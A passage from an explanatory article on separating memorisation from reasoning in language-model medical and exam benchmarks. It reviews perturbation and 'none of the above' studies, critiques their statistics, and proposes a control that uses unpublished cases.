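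For the gender and style changes, Gourabathina and colleagues instead report that models were less consistent than people. Their measure makes this conclusion doubtful. They used mutual information, which indicates how well the decision on the original case predicts the decision on the altered version. It cannot exceed the entropy of the decisions, a measure of how varied they are. A model that recommends home care for 2 per cent of patients can score at most about 0.10, even if its decisions never change. People who recommend it for 40 per cent can reach 0.67. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low even if their answers had been completely stable.

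MedPerturb was also not designed to detect memorisation. It records which treatment people and models choose, but not whether the choice is right, so it cannot show that altering a case stopped a model from relying on a remembered answer. It is useful here mainly because it compares how people and models respond to the same changes.

### Replacing the correct option

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that remembers the original answer will not find it on the list, and has to reject all the remaining options to answer correctly. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed this as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation.

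In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered 100 MedQA exam questions so that a new option was the correct answer. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct, then asked six models to reason step by step through the original and altered versions of each.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall |
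|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 16 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 26 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 34 points |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 37 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 38 points |

The article's text and table assign the falls for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, so it is unclear which of the three was the most robust. The published confidence intervals also do not match the sample. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, so they may come from an earlier set of 74 questions. DeepSeek-R1's fall is statistically significant only if almost no question changed from wrong to right. The large falls for the last four models do not depend on these details.

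Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same, but the task is different. Many medical questions ask for the best option, which a test-taker can find by comparing the options. When that option is missing, the test-taker has to decide whether the next best is good enough, which requires a stricter judgement. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from biology. If a question describes a fetus and "a fetus" is removed from the options, "an embryo" becomes a tempting answer.

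People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students averaged 61 per cent on ordinary questions and 42 per cent on these. In their own tests of 28 models on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, most models lost between 30 and 50 per cent of their accuracy when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Scores stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong option, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop.

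Training a model on the new format recovers much of the lost accuracy. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none of the above" among the options, and its accuracy rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent on questions where that was the right answer. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed. Such training does not erase memorised answers, so a large part of the original fall must have come from the unfamiliar format. Some of the improvement came from the model choosing "none of the above" more often, since its accuracy fell from 64 to 55 per cent on questions where that option was wrong.

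Removing the answer options altogether also lowers scores. In tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, it cut average accuracy by 31 points, and the two medical models lost the most. A model that had memorised a question with its answer would not have needed the options, because it still had the full question. The drop is better explained by the help that options give and the greater difficulty of producing an exact answer than by memorisation.

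### A control for the added difficulty

Evaluators can separate recall from difficulty by making the same alteration to two groups of cases, one the model may have trained on and one it cannot have. If the alteration only makes cases harder, scores should fall equally in both groups. In the invented example below, the unpublished cases could be private records or cases first published after the training cutoff.

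| Cases | Original version | Altered version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Unpublished | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The alteration lowers the score by 10 points even when recall is impossible, so the loss of recall accounts for the other 10 points of the fall on published cases. Those other 10 points are the inflation m(1 − A) in the earlier formula. If A is 60 per cent, m, the share of cases the model can recall, would be 25 per cent. The two groups need not be equally hard before the alteration, as long as it makes both harder by the same amount. The alteration also has to block recall completely, or the estimate will be too low.

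Sánchez Salido and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison, using MMLU and a university entrance exam that had never been public. In the English versions, replacing the correct option lowered the models' average accuracy from about 66 to 30 per cent on MMLU and from about 69 to 36 per cent on the private exam. The fall on the private exam was roughly nine tenths as large as the fall on MMLU, even though the models could not have memorised the private questions.

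The researchers interpret the larger fall on MMLU as a sign of contamination. It may be, but some questions in the private exam seem to have only three options, which leaves fewer wrong answers to reject. Their figures show larger falls on translations than on questions in the original language, although they report the opposite, which would be expected if the models had memorised the questions. On MMLU, models lost an average of 56.9 per cent of their accuracy in the original English and 58.4 per cent in Spanish. On the private exam, which was written in Spanish, the loss was also slightly larger in translation.

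The study by Bedi and colleagues included no unpublished questions, so we cannot tell how much of the fall in scores came from recall and how much from added difficulty. A few dozen new questions, written by the same kind of exam writers and altered in the same way, would have allowed that comparison. Having physicians answer the original and altered versions would show how much harder the altered questions are for people.

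Evaluators can also look at which wrong answer a model gives. Suppose a physician rewrote the athlete's case, keeping the 18-year-old professional with fevers and abdominal pain but changing his scans and biopsies to clearly show Crohn's disease. An ordinary error might be appendicitis or an infection. If the model answered "a swallowed toothpick", and physicians who had never read the original case did not, the most likely reason would be recall of it.
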